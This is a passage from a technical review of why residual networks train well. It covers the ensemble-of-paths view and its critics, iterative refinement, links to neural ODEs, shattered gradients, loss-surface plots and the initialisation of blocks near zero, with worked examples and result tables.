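The paths that matter most may get longer during training. In *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, Littwin and Wolf (2016) analysed a simplified residual network in which the loss depends mainly on paths whose length is near a fraction β/(1 + β) of the full depth, where β grows with the scale of the weights. This is the expression above with β in place of r. With a common initialisation, the fraction starts below one half. It rises as training increases the learned scales in batch normalisation, so the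 network relies on longer paths as it improves. Littwin and Wolf observed these scales growing in a 10-layer network trained on artificial data, but their theory needs assumptions that they admit are false for real networks, including that the inputs to different paths are statistically independent.

Veit and colleagues tested their conclusion by training a new network with only 23 of its 54 blocks, chosen at random, active in each mini-batch. Paths through 23 blocks have an average length of 11.5, near the middle of the effective range. The new network had a test error of 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for one trained with all its blocks active, and the difference was not statistically significant. Long paths are therefore unnecessary for training a good 110-layer network. The experiment doesn't isolate path length, though, because randomly dropping blocks also reduces overfitting, which could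 have hidden a loss from training without long paths.

The distinction between short and long paths also changes what a deletion costs. A path of length x survives the deletion of d blocks only if all x of its blocks are among the n − d that remain. The surviving share is therefore

C(n − d, x) / C(n, x).

For a single deletion this comes to 1 − x/n. In a 54-block network, about 80% of the paths of length 11 survive, compared with half of those of length 27. For ten deletions the shares are:

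| Path length | Share that survives |
|---|---|
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 17 | 1.5% |
| 27 | 0.035% |

Veit and colleagues pointed out that many effective paths remain after ten deletions. About 2.5 billion remain at length 10 alone. But most of the effective paths are gone, even at length 5. An ensemble that averages its members' answers can lose nine-tenths of them with little harm, but a residual network adds its paths together rather than averaging them. The table is consistent with an error that rises slowly at first and then steeply, but it can't be used to predict an error of 20%.

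Researchers still use path length to measure depth. In *The Effective Depth Paradox*, Fischer and Pitts (2026) defined a network's effective depth as its average path length, counting every path equally, and compared eight image classifiers on CIFAR-10. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with effective depth and 0.94 with layer count. Fischer and Pitts acknowledge that eight networks from three families are too few to tell the two measures apart. For language models, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) cite the path view in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* but use a different measure, based on how similar the running sum is from layer to layer. They warn that a low value does not mean layers go unused.

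### Objections to the word "ensemble"

The first version of the paper by Veit and colleagues had a bolder title, *Residual Networks are Exponential Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016). It proposed "multiplicity", the number of paths, as a third dimension of a network beside width and depth. Six referees reviewed the paper for NIPS 2016, and several found the experiments more convincing than the interpretation. One suggested claiming only that the networks "behave like" ensembles, and the final title uses that wording.

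Their most basic objection was mathematical. The gradient does split into paths. Let Jᵢ be the matrix of slopes of Fᵢ at the input that block i actually receives, and let I be the identity matrix, which stands for the link. By the chain rule, the derivative of three blocks is

(I + J₃)(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₃ + J₂J₁ + J₃J₁ + J₃J₂ + J₃J₂J₁,

with one term for each of the eight paths. In the three-block example from the introduction, the slopes at an input of 4 are 0.5, 1 and −0.25. The path of length 0 contributes 1, the paths of length 1 contribute 1.25, those of length 2 contribute 0.125 and the longest contributes −0.125. The total is 2.25, as before. Even here the paths are not independent, because the second block has a slope of 1 only when the first has raised its input above 4.

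The output does not split in this way, because F₃(a + b) equals F₃(a) + F₃(b) only if F₃ is linear, and the blocks of a real network are not. In the example, running the input of 4 along each path separately gives 4, 2, 0, −1, 0, −0.5, 0 and 0, which add up to 4.5, but the network's output is 6. The second block adds its input's excess over 4. Neither the original 4 nor the first block's 2 exceeds 4, so the second block contributes nothing on any separate path. In the full network it receives their sum, 6, and contributes 2. One referee noted that the unravelled equation for three blocks has at best four terms that could be called models: the input and the outputs of the three blocks.

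The paths of a residual network also share weights and train together, unlike the members of an ordinary ensemble. The referee who counted four models also complained that the paper never defined "ensemble". A definition loose enough to allow for these differences might fit almost any network.

The lesion results also have a simpler explanation. If each block adds little compared with the running sum, deleting one changes little, whether or not the network resembles an ensemble. A referee reported checking that the additions were small. Chang, Meng and colleagues (2017) later published such measurements for a 110-layer ResNet in *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View*, and they took the small additions as a sign of gradual refinement. Only the first block of each stage had a large output relative to its input. In the second and third stages that is the downsampling block,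 so this explanation accounts for the uneven damage that path counting does not explain.

The same referee warned that the paths might form an "echo chamber", an ensemble whose members all give the same answer. Such an ensemble would survive deletions just as well, but combining its members would add nothing. The lesion experiments measured only the error after deletion, so they can't rule this out.

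Stochastic depth trains a network to work with blocks missing. Veit and colleagues repeated the single-block deletions on a network trained this way and found it only slightly more robust than an ordinary ResNet, mainly at the downsampling blocks. They concluded that the blocks of an ordinary ResNet already depend little on one another. A referee thought stochastic depth improved robustness a good deal, and that the comparison therefore did not seem to support the ensemble hypothesis.

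### Shallow networks with many branches

If a deep residual network works mainly through short paths, a shallow network with enough of them should do as well. Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, put several functions side by side in each block, so that a block with k of them computes

y = x + F¹(x) + F²(x) + … + Fᵏ(x).

On CIFAR-10, a 14-layer network with ten functions per block had an error of 6.42%, close to the 6.61% of the original 110-layer ResNet and the 6.37% of the pre-activation version. All three networks have the same number of parameters, but no path in the 14-layer network enters more than six blocks. An 8-layer network with 23 functions per block and the same number of parameters did worse, at 7.37%.

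The comparisons at other sizes suggest a minimum depth. In each row of this table the two networks have about the same number of parameters:

| Network with four functions per block | Error | Ordinary ResNet | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 9.28% | 24 layers | 7.75% |
| 20 layers | 6.31% | 68 layers | 6.27% |
| 30 layers | 5.89% | 110 layers | 6.02% |

Abdi and Nahavandi put the threshold at about 20 layers for this dataset and type of block. Above it, adding branches worked at least as well as adding layers. On ImageNet, a 101-layer network with two functions per block had an error of 21.53%, compared with 21.66% for a 200-layer ResNet.

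These results support the claim that very long paths are unnecessary, but they do not show that the number of paths matters. Abdi and Nahavandi counted 2ᵏ paths through a block with k parallel functions, which includes combinations of several functions. But a single path can go through only one of these functions or skip them all, so each block offers k + 1 choices. By that count, the 14-layer network has 11⁶, or about 1.8 million, paths. The 110-layer ResNet has ten billion times as many and is no more accurate. Ten parallel functions are also roughly equivalent to one function ten times as wide, so the experiment could equally be read as comparing wide networks with deep ones.

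Having paths of different lengths may be useful in itself. In *ResNets Are Deeper Than You Think*, Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand (2025) note that the 2016 path account dealt only with how easily a network trains. To reduce the role of training, they took networks that had already learned their task and gradually made some of the nonlinear units linear. Linearizing individual channels leaves a mix of short and long paths, counted in nonlinear steps, while linearizing whole layers leaves every path the same length. The networks with mixed path lengths consistently performed better, so long paths may add something to the finished network even if they contribute little gradient.

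### A formal expansion

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, set out to put the ensemble view on a mathematical footing. They multiply each block's function by a number λ, so that the block computes x + λF(x), and expand the network in powers of λ. For n blocks with input z, the output is

z + λ Σ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σ Fⱼ′(z)Fᵢ(z) + terms in λ³ and higher.

The first sum runs over all blocks and the second over all pairs in which block i comes before block j. Fⱼ′(z) is the matrix of slopes of Fⱼ at z.

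The proof adds one block at a time. Suppose the formula holds for the first n − 1 blocks, and call their output X. The last block then produces X + λFₙ(X). A Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point from its value and slopes there, turns λFₙ(X) into

λFₙ(z) + λ² Σ Fₙ′(z)Fᵢ(z) + higher terms.

These are exactly the terms that must be added to the formula for n − 1 blocks to get the formula for n blocks. If the network's final layer only multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant, the network's output splits in the same way, into the sum of a base model that skips every block, n models that use one block, n(n − 1)/2 that use two, and so on.

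This answers the objection about nonlinear blocks, but it changes the members of the ensemble. The term for two blocks applies a linear approximation of Fⱼ to the output of Fᵢ, rather than computing Fⱼ(Fᵢ(z)), which someone could run separately as a small network. Higher terms involve higher derivatives, and Dherin and Munn call them much harder to interpret. Because the terms still share weights, Dherin and Munn concede that the analogy with an ensemble "is not exact".

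The expansion is also local, because it describes each block by its behaviour at z, while later blocks receive z plus everything added before them. This is a serious restriction with ReLU, whose slope changes abruptly at zero. In the three-block example with an input of 3.6, the second block adds nothing and has a slope of 0 at that value, so every term that involves it vanishes and the expansion gives 4.05. In the real network, the first block raises the running value to 5.4, the second block adds 1.4, and the output is 5.1. With λ = 0.2, the running value would stay below 4 and the expansion would be exact. Ordinary ResNets have λ = 1, and the theorem does not guarantee that the first few terms describe them well.

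Dherin and Munn use the expansion mainly to explain why deep residual networks need normalisation. The number of terms grows exponentially with depth, so without some control the output can grow out of bounds. A small λ offsets this growth. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with networks of up to 1,000 blocks. Without batch normalisation, networks with λ = 1 trained at 10 blocks but not at 100. With λ = 1/√n, a 100-block network reached 89.0% accuracy, the same as with batch normalisation, and a 1,000-block network reached 86.8%, compared with 88.3% with batch normalisation. The smaller λ = 1/n also kept training stable but gave only 81.5% at 1,000 blocks. These results support scaling down the blocks, which earlier methods such as Fixup and SkipInit had already done for other reasons, but they do not test whether the terms of the expansion act as separate models.

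## Residual blocks as steps of refinement, 2016 to 2022

When Veit and colleagues deleted or swapped blocks in a trained ResNet, later blocks received inputs unlike any they had processed in training, but the network still classified most images correctly. Greff and colleagues asked how a layer can keep working when its input depends on which other layers are present. Counting paths does not answer this question, because a path is useful only if each block on it can work with the input it gets from earlier blocks.

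### The same features throughout a stage

In the usual picture of deep learning, every layer builds new features from the previous layer's, such as shapes from edges and objects from shapes. Deleting a layer should then give the next one the wrong kind of input, as seems to happen in a VGG network. Greff and colleagues proposed that highway and residual networks move to a new level of abstraction only at the start of a stage, where they change size. In this view, which they called unrolled iterative estimation, the first block of a stage makes a rough estimate of that stage's features, and the remaining blocks improve the estimate without changing what each channel represents. If a block's predecessor is deleted, or the block swaps places with a neighbour, it therefore still receives an estimate of the features it works on, though perhaps a rougher one.

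To illustrate the idea, Greff and colleagues reproduced a visualisation by Chu, Yang and Tadinada, who had followed one channel through the three blocks of the first stage of a 50-layer ResNet. After the first block, three of the nine image patches that activated the channel most showed light sources and six showed bright reflections. In later blocks, eight of the nine showed reflections. The channel had become more selective but still responded to the same kind of feature.

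The formal version treats each block's output as a statistical estimate. Let aₖ be the value of one feature after block k, and let A be the value that the feature is approaching. Both depend on the image. The condition is that, averaged over images,

mean(aₖ − A) = 0.

Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. It may be far off for any single image, but its errors average to zero. If the condition holds for two consecutive blocks, subtracting one equation from the other gives mean(aₖ − aₖ₋₁) = 0. A residual block computes aₖ = aₖ₋₁ + F, where F is the change it adds, so the condition becomes mean(F) = 0. Batch normalisation makes this plausible, because it gives every channel a mean of zero before it adds the learned shift.

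The highway equation follows from the same condition. Suppose a layer computes a second unbiased estimate, H. Any weighted average of H and the old estimate a is also unbiased if the weights sum to 1. The best weights are those that minimise the variance of the error. If the two errors are independent, the weight on H should be

T = Var(a − A) / (Var(a − A) + Var(H − A)),

and the new estimate is T · H + (1 − T) · a, which is a highway layer. For example, if the old estimate has an error variance of 1 and the new one a variance of 4, then T is 0.2 and the combined variance is 0.8, lower than either. This also gives the gate's starting bias a meaning. A bias of −3 amounts to an initial assumption that the new estimate's error variance is about 20 times the old one's.

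The residual derivation is less informative, since any new value equals the old one plus some change. The derivation therefore depends entirely on the zero-mean condition, which is easy to satisfy. A block could replace a channel that detects fur with one that detects wheels and still meet the condition if both had the same average over the images.

Greff and colleagues checked the condition on the original 50-layer ResNet with 5,000 validation images from ImageNet. In the first three stages, the mean error was close to zero after every block, and its standard deviation fell from block to block. In the fourth stage, which has three blocks, the early estimates were too low on average. They called this a probable weak link in the architecture, but it could equally mean that the last stage does something other than refine. The falling standard deviation is weaker evidence of refinement than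 it looks, because if the stage's final output stands in for the unknown A, the error after a block consists of what the remaining blocks will add, and fewer blocks remain each time.

They also returned to the question of gates. Kaiming He and colleagues had found that highway-style gates did badly in deep ResNets, but they had computed each gate with a single 1×1 convolution. Greff and colleagues gave the gates the same kind of layers as the main function and kept the total number of parameters about equal to the ResNet's. Their 50-layer highway network reached a top-5 error on ImageNet of 7.53%, against 7.17% for the ResNet, and it needed no tuning of the bias. (Top-5 error counts an image as wrong only if the right class is missing from the network's five best guesses.)

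In a small language model, gates did much better than simple addition. Two highway layers gave a perplexity of 79.1, where lower means better prediction of the next word. Four residual layers gave 91.3, hardly better than a plain layer's 92.6. Greff and colleagues suggested that this task requires the network to replace some features outright. A gate can do that by blocking the old value, but a residual block has to learn to subtract it.

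### Moving against the loss gradient

Jastrzębski and colleagues gave refinement a definition that they could test on each block. Let E(x) be the loss that results when the final classifier reads the running sum x directly, and let g be the gradient of E at x. A block changes x to x + F(x). A Taylor expansion around x gives

E(x + F(x)) = E(x) + F(x) · g + terms of order F².

The dot product F(x) · g multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. If the update is small, the remaining terms hardly matter, and the loss falls whenever the dot product is negative. Repeating the expansion for every block from block i + 1 to the last block n gives

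E(xₙ) ≈ E(xᵢ) + Fᵢ₊₁(xᵢ) · gᵢ + … + Fₙ(xₙ₋₁) · gₙ₋₁.

Training lowers the left-hand side, so it favours blocks whose updates have a negative dot product with the gradient. Each block then acts somewhat like a step of gradient descent, but it changes the activations for one image rather than the weights.

In an example where the running sum has two entries, the gradient of the loss with respect to that sum is (0.5, −0.2), and a block adds the update (−0.1, 0.05). The dot product of the gradient and the update is 0.5 × (−0.1) + (−0.2) × 0.05 = −0.06, so the block should lower the loss by about 0.06. The cosine, which is the dot product divided by both vectors' lengths, is −0.997, so the update points almost exactly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. An update of (−0.1, −0.2) is twice as long but should lower the loss by only about 0.01, because its cosine is −0.08.

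The expansion shows a tendency that individual blocks need not follow. Some terms of the sum can be positive even when the total is negative. A block may also add something that the classifier can use only after later blocks have transformed it.

To see what blocks do in practice, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained four residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Two standard designs, the 110-layer ResNet and a wide ResNet with twelve blocks, had convolutions on the links between stages. The other two networks had no such convolutions. One was a chain of ten blocks of equal width, and the other had three groups of ten blocks with simple pooling between the groups.

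The average cosine was negative for every block in all four networks, and more strongly negative in the later blocks. In the last block of the 110-layer network it was around −0.1. This is well outside chance, since the running sum there has 4,096 entries and two random vectors with that many entries typically have a cosine of about ±0.016. But a cosine of −0.1 means that only about 1% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient. The rest has no first-order effect on the loss, so "gradient step" describes a small part of what the block adds.

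In the two networks without convolutions between stages, the first block's output was up to twice as long as its input, and later blocks added far less. Deleting the first few blocks of these networks was catastrophic, while deleting most later blocks made little difference. Both contrasts were milder in the two standard networks. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that some layers in a ResNet build new representations and most of the blocks after them refine what those layers produce. Convolutions between stages do much of the building, but in networks without them the early blocks have to do it.

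They then looked at which images the late blocks affect. They called an image borderline if a change of less than 10% in probability would flip the prediction to or from the correct class. Over the last five blocks of the 110-layer network, overall accuracy barely changed, but the next block corrected a large share of the borderline images. This somewhat increased the loss on images that the network already classified correctly. On the test images, the overall loss rose after the last block.

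The gradient test carries over to transformers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the cosine between a layer's update and the loss gradient was negative at least 95% of the time at every layer of a language model.

### Small steps or the same step repeated

The word "refinement" covers two claims. The weak claim is that each block makes a small change that tends to lower the loss. The strong claim is that all the blocks in a stage perform the same operation, so one block applied repeatedly could replace them. Gradient descent has both properties because it takes small downhill steps using a fixed rule, but a ResNet could have only the first. The measurements of cosine and size support the weak claim for later blocks but do not test the strong one.

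Researchers who cite iterative inference today usually mean the weak claim. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of transformers for tabular data, describes iterative inference as each layer updating the residual stream to improve the prediction, and treats this as compatible with the view that individual components have specialised roles.

In *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex* (2016), Liao and Poggio conjectured that ResNets work well mainly because they approximate recurrent computations. If every block computes the same function F, a chain of residual blocks is exactly a recurrent network that applies F at each time step and adds the result to its state. The conjecture would also fit the brain, where the main visual pathway has only about half a dozen areas but many recurrent connections within each.

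On CIFAR-10, their networks with shared weights kept most of the accuracy of the ordinary versions, as long as batch normalisation used separate statistics for each repetition. But the networks were shallow. One repeated its block about ten times, and another had three stages with three repetitions each.

Jastrzębski and colleagues tested repetition at greater depth. They first took a trained 110-layer ResNet and ran its last block 20 extra times. The activations exploded until the researchers scaled down the block's output. With the scaling, the cosine stayed negative at every extra step, and the training loss fell from 0.0012 to 0.001. Accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, but there were only 51 such images on average, so the gain was about five images out of 10,000. The test loss also rose. The block could continue in a useful direction for more steps than it had in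 training, but the extra steps achieved very little.

They next trained 110-layer networks in which, within each stage, every block from the fifth onward shared one set of weights. These networks had about a third of the usual number of parameters, roughly as many as an ordinary 38-layer ResNet. They fitted the training data about as well as that ResNet but did worse on held-out images.

The activations and gradients of the shared networks were already exploding before training began, because the same operation acted on the sum repeatedly. Suppose, in a simplified case without normalisation, that each of ten blocks adds a vector half as long as its input. With independent random weights, each addition is nearly at right angles to the sum, and the sum grows about threefold over the ten blocks. With shared weights, each repetition tends to pull the sum toward the direction that the block stretches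 most, and the next repetition stretches it again. If every addition pointed in the same direction as the sum, the sum would grow 58-fold.

Jastrzębski and colleagues controlled the explosion by giving each repetition its own normalisation statistics, scale and shift, and by starting the scale at 0.1. The table shows test errors with this repair:

| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
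| 38 layers, separate blocks | 0.57 million | 6.99% | 29.66% |
| 110 layers, shared blocks | 0.57 million | 6.62% | 29.94% |
| 182 layers, shared blocks | 0.58 million | 6.97% | 29.33% |
| 110 layers, separate blocks | 1.74 million | 6.13% | 27.54% |

Repeating a block brought small gains over a shallower network with the same number of parameters, though on CIFAR-100 only at greater depth. A network of the same depth with separate blocks was more than two percentage points better on CIFAR-100. The shared blocks were not quite identical, since each repetition had its own normalisation. In these networks, the blocks of a stage do similar work, but the differences between them affect accuracy.

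### A block as an Euler step

The continuous-time version of refinement is based on the idea that the operation changes gradually with depth, a middle ground between all blocks being the same and each block being different. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) built on earlier observations that x + F(x) looks like one step of Euler's method.

An ordinary differential equation (ODE) gives the rate at which a quantity changes at each moment: dx/dt = f(x, t). Euler's method solves it approximately by moving in small steps of size ε:

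x(t + ε) ≈ x(t) + ε · f(x(t), t).

With ε = 1 this is a residual block, and time corresponds to depth. For example, if dx/dt = x and x starts at 1, the exact value at t = 1 is e, or about 2.718. One step gives 2, ten steps give 2.594 and a hundred give 2.705. These correspond to chains of 1, 10 and 100 blocks, where each block adds 1, 1/10 or 1/100 of its input, respectively.

Chen and colleagues used the continuous limit as their model. They learned a single function f, which may depend on t, and let a standard numerical solver choose the steps. To compute gradients, they solved a second equation backward in time and recomputed the states along the way instead of storing them, so the memory needed for training does not grow with depth.

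"Neural Ordinary Differential Equations" (2018) replaced the six residual blocks of a small ResNet with a single differential equation and tested the resulting network on MNIST. The error was 0.42%, compared with 0.41% for the ResNet, and the number of parameters fell from 0.60 million to 0.22 million. MNIST is an easy test, on which even a network with one hidden layer has an error of only 1.60%. The result shows that one smoothly varying operation can be enough for a simple task, but it does not show whether separate blocks, trained in the ordinary way, come to resemble such an operation.

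### Do trained ResNets approach a differential equation?

The usual argument that a ResNet approaches a neural ODE as it gets deeper assumes that each block's addition shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of blocks, and that the weights change smoothly from one block to the next. Smooth weights are a milder form of the strong claim, since neighbouring blocks would do almost the same thing but distant ones could differ.

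In *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks* (2021), Cohen, Cont and colleagues trained networks of many depths, up to 10,321 layers, and found three patterns in how the weights changed with depth.

In fully connected networks with tanh, a smooth function that squeezes its input between −1 and 1, the weights did follow a smooth curve, but they shrank as the network got deeper, and the multiplier on each block shrank more slowly than 1/n. The limit is a different ODE in which the nonlinear function drops out, because the input to tanh becomes tiny and tanh is almost a straight line near zero.

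In fully connected ReLU networks, the weights varied irregularly from block to block around a smooth trend. The matching limit would be a stochastic differential equation, which includes a random term. When Cohen and colleagues removed the irregular part and kept the trend, the training loss rose about tenfold. The differences between neighbouring blocks were therefore part of what the network had learned, which is direct evidence against the strong claim for these networks.

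In convolutional networks with up to 121 residual connections, trained on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, the largest weights hardly shrank with depth. This suggested that a few large weights account for much of the computation, which neither kind of differential equation describes. A follow-up, *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (2022), again found at least three patterns, none of which matched the assumptions behind neural ODEs.

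Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, built the 1/n factor into the network, as x + F(x)/n, and asked whether that was enough to keep the network close to an ODE. Small steps alone do not guarantee this. The factor barely changed accuracy, with a 101-layer ResNet scoring 77.9% on ImageNet with it and 77.8% without it.

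Their counterexample has one weight θ per block, which alternates between 1 and −1, and a block function equal to θ². In a network of n blocks, each block adds 1/n, so the whole network adds 1. In an ODE that joins up the weights, θ has to pass through zero between 1 and −1. The average of θ² along that path is 1/3, so the ODE adds only 1/3, and the gap of 2/3 remains however many blocks there are.

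Whether training produces smooth weights depends on where it starts. Sander and colleagues proved that in networks with linear blocks, weights that start close to their neighbours' stay close throughout training, provided the initial loss is small. Marion, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs*, extended this to nonlinear blocks with smooth activation functions. They then trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using either ReLU or GELU, a smooth function of similar shape, and judged the smoothness of the weights by eye:

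| Activation | Starting weights | Smooth after training? | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | same in every block | yes | 79.9% |
| GELU | independent | no | 85.7% |
| ReLU | same in every block | no | 88.1% |
| ReLU | independent | no | 88.4% |

Only the first of these networks behaved like a neural ODE, and it was the least accurate. Ordinary ResNets use ReLU and independent starting weights, so on this evidence they do not have smooth weights.

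Sander and colleagues also tested whether a network could train without storing its activations. If each block makes a small enough step, subtracting F(xₖ₊₁)/n from xₖ₊₁ should nearly recover xₖ. They reconstructed activations this way in the 23 blocks of the third stage of a 101-layer ResNet, and training on ImageNet failed. In their theory, the failure comes from step size, because the reconstruction error shrinks only as 1/n, whether or not the weights are smooth.

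The method worked in much deeper networks that started from repeated blocks. A ResNet in which the eight blocks of each stage shared their weights, so that each stage repeated one operation, reached 73.1% on ImageNet, within five points of the ordinary 101-layer network. Copying those weights into a network with 100 blocks per stage, then letting the blocks differ during further training, raised accuracy to 75.1% and closed part of the gap.

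More recent theory shows that a ResNet can approach an ODE even if its weights don't change smoothly from block to block. *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022) had linked independent starting weights to a stochastic equation when blocks are scaled by 1/√n. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, proved that networks with such weights approach an ODE when the factor is 1/n. Each block then contributes so little that the random differences between neighbours average out. The running sum follows the average effect of all the weights that a block at that depth might have.

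This holds even if every block has only one hidden unit, because many thin blocks in a row act like one wide block. After a fixed number of training steps, the distance from the limit is at most of order 1/n + 1/√(nM), where M is the number of hidden units per block. In *Outputs Converge Faster than Hidden States in Trained Deep ResNets*, Gibson and Reisinger (2026) proved that the network's predictions approach their limit faster than the running sum does, because most errors in the sum lie in directions that barely affect the output.

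In such a network, the weak claim can hold without the strong one. Neighbouring blocks have different weights but similar average effects, so swapping two of them should do little harm. Running one block many times in place of its neighbours would be riskier, because its random part would add up instead of averaging out, much as the activations did in the networks with shared blocks. However, the theorem assumes smooth block functions and additions scaled by 1/n, and an ordinary ResNet has neither.

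## Why residual networks train well: explanations since 2017

The ResNet team had found that deep plain networks trained badly even though their gradients were a healthy size, but did not establish why. Since 2017, researchers have looked for explanations in other properties of the gradient, in how the loss varies around a trained network's weights, and in what a network computes before training.

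### Gradients that stop agreeing

The gradient for a mini-batch is the average of the gradients for its examples. If those gradients point in similar directions, the average is large and useful, but if their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) showed that this cancellation becomes more likely as a plain ReLU network gets deeper.

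"The Shattered Gradients Problem" (Balduzzi et al., 2017) started with a toy network that turns one number into another, with 200 ReLU units in each layer and random weights. It measured the slope of the network's output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the slope changed gradually from one input to the next. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, so the slope at one input didn't help predict the slope at the next. A 50-layer residual network fell between the two.

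A counting argument shows why the gradients for different inputs become less correlated with depth. A ReLU unit passes a gradient back only if it is active, meaning its input is positive. The gradient for one input is therefore a sum over all routes through its active units, and two inputs have correlated gradients only to the extent that they share routes. Suppose each of two inputs activates half the units in every layer, and a quarter of the units are active for both. Then half of the units active for one input are also active for the other, so the fraction of shared routes halves at every layer. After n layers the correlation is 1/2ⁿ, or about 0.001 at ten layers. The variance of each gradient stays at 1, so the gradients neither vanish nor explode.

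A residual connection adds a path that is the same for every input, which keeps the gradients at different inputs more correlated. Without normalisation, each block multiplies the variance of these gradients by 1 + 1 and their covariance by 1 + ½, where the first 1 in each sum comes from the residual connection. The correlation is therefore multiplied by ¾ per block, compared with ½ per layer in a network without residual connections. Batch normalisation inside the blocks slows the decline to roughly 1/√n at a depth of n layers. For a 100-layer residual network with batch normalisation, the predicted correlation is about 0.1, or 0.7 if every block's output is also scaled by 0.1.

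In a plain network, by contrast, batch normalisation makes the gradients for different inputs less alike. Without it, many units in deep layers are active for every input or for none, whereas normalisation makes most of them active for about half the inputs. This makes better use of the nonlinearity, but different inputs then share fewer active paths through the network. The normalised plain networks of 2015 could therefore have had gradients of a reasonable size for each image but little similarity between the gradients for different images. Balduzzi and colleagues found this pattern in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where the average gradient over a mini-batch, relative to its spread, shrank much faster with depth in plain networks than in residual ones.

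"The Shattered Gradients Problem" (2017) tested whether shattering causes the training difficulty by removing it without adding residual connections. Its "looks linear" initialisation relies on the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Each layer outputs both ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), and the next layer starts with weights W on the first and −W on the second. This makes the network linear at the start, with the same gradient for every input. It becomes nonlinear as training changes the two sets of weights so that they are no longer exact opposites. On CIFAR-10, plain networks of up to 198 layers with this initialisation trained about as well as residual networks. An ordinary plain network of 198 layers did worse than a linear model, which gets 40% right.

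This is good evidence, though the "looks linear" networks also started from orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of a vector, while the others started from ordinary random weights. Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers*, later had trouble optimising networks with the "looks linear" initialisation. They suspected that small weight changes upset the mirror symmetry too quickly. The theory covers only untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to lessen once training began.

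### The loss surface

In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017), Li, Xu and colleagues plotted how the loss changes as a trained network's weights move along two random directions. A naive plot of this kind can mislead, because multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves a ReLU network's output unchanged but changes how steep the surface looks. Li and colleagues therefore rescaled each filter in the random directions to the same length as the corresponding filter in the network.

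At 20 layers, the surfaces of plain and residual networks on CIFAR-10 looked much alike, smooth and bowl-shaped near the centre. At 56 layers the plain network's surface had become chaotic, with steep walls and large areas where the downhill direction did not point toward the minimum. The residual network's surface kept nearly the same shape up to 110 layers. The errors followed the pictures:

| Layers | Residual: training error | Residual: test error | Plain: training error | Plain: test error |
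|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.29% | 7.37% | 0.56% | 8.18% |
| 56 | 0.05% | 5.89% | 0.70% | 10.83% |
| 110 | 0.04% | 5.79% | 8.73% | 16.44% |

The two deeper plain networks in the table started with a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1. At 0.1, the 56-layer plain network ended with a training error of 6.49%, nine times its error at 0.01. Much of the degradation at that depth therefore seems to come from steps that are too large for a rough loss surface. But a 156-layer plain network failed to train even at very low learning rates.

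A plot in two directions could miss roughness in the millions of others. Li and colleagues checked for this by computing the most negative and most positive curvature in any direction at each plotted point. Where the surface looked convex, the most negative curvature was very small compared with the most positive. The plots still show only the area around the point where training ended, and calling the surface rough partly restates that the network is hard to train. Residual connections are also not the only way to get a smooth surface, since plain 56-layer networks with several times as many filters per layer showed no chaotic regions.

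### Blocks that start close to zero

Residual connections alone do not make very deep networks trainable. De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, cite an estimate that the connections only about double the trainable depth. They argue that the rest of the benefit comes from how the connections interact with normalisation.

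Standard initialisation gives F(x) about the same variance as x. The two are uncorrelated when the weights are random, so their variances add, and each block doubles the variance of the running sum x + F(x). After 50 blocks the variance has grown by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. If F begins with batch normalisation, however, its output has a variance of about 1 whatever the size of x. The running sum then has a variance of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and F contributes only 1/(ℓ + 1) of the variance of block ℓ's output, or about 2% for the 50th block. Most blocks of a deep network therefore start out close to copying their input, and this tendency grows with depth.

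If this is what makes normalised networks trainable, a small multiplier on F should work as well. De and Smith removed batch normalisation and put a single learnable number α at the end of each block, a method they called SkipInit. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks with n blocks:

| Treatment of each block | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 93.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
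| F times α, starting at 1 | 93.0% | failed | failed |
| x + F(x) divided by √2 | 92.4% | 88.9% | failed |
| F times α, starting at 1/√n | 93.0% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| F times α, starting at 0 | 93.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% |

Dividing the sum of F and x by √2 stops the variance from growing, but F and x still contribute equally. The 1,000-layer network still failed with this change, so stable signals are not enough. The theory of shattered gradients also predicts this failure, because the division does not change the correlation of the gradients, which still falls by a factor of ¾ per block.

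The result also suggests why short paths dominate. A branch that scales down the forward signal scales down the gradient by the same factor on the way back. Halfway through a 54-block network, that factor is about 1/√27, or 0.19. This is not far from the factor of 0.25 per block that reproduced the path measurements of Veit and colleagues, although they measured a trained network.

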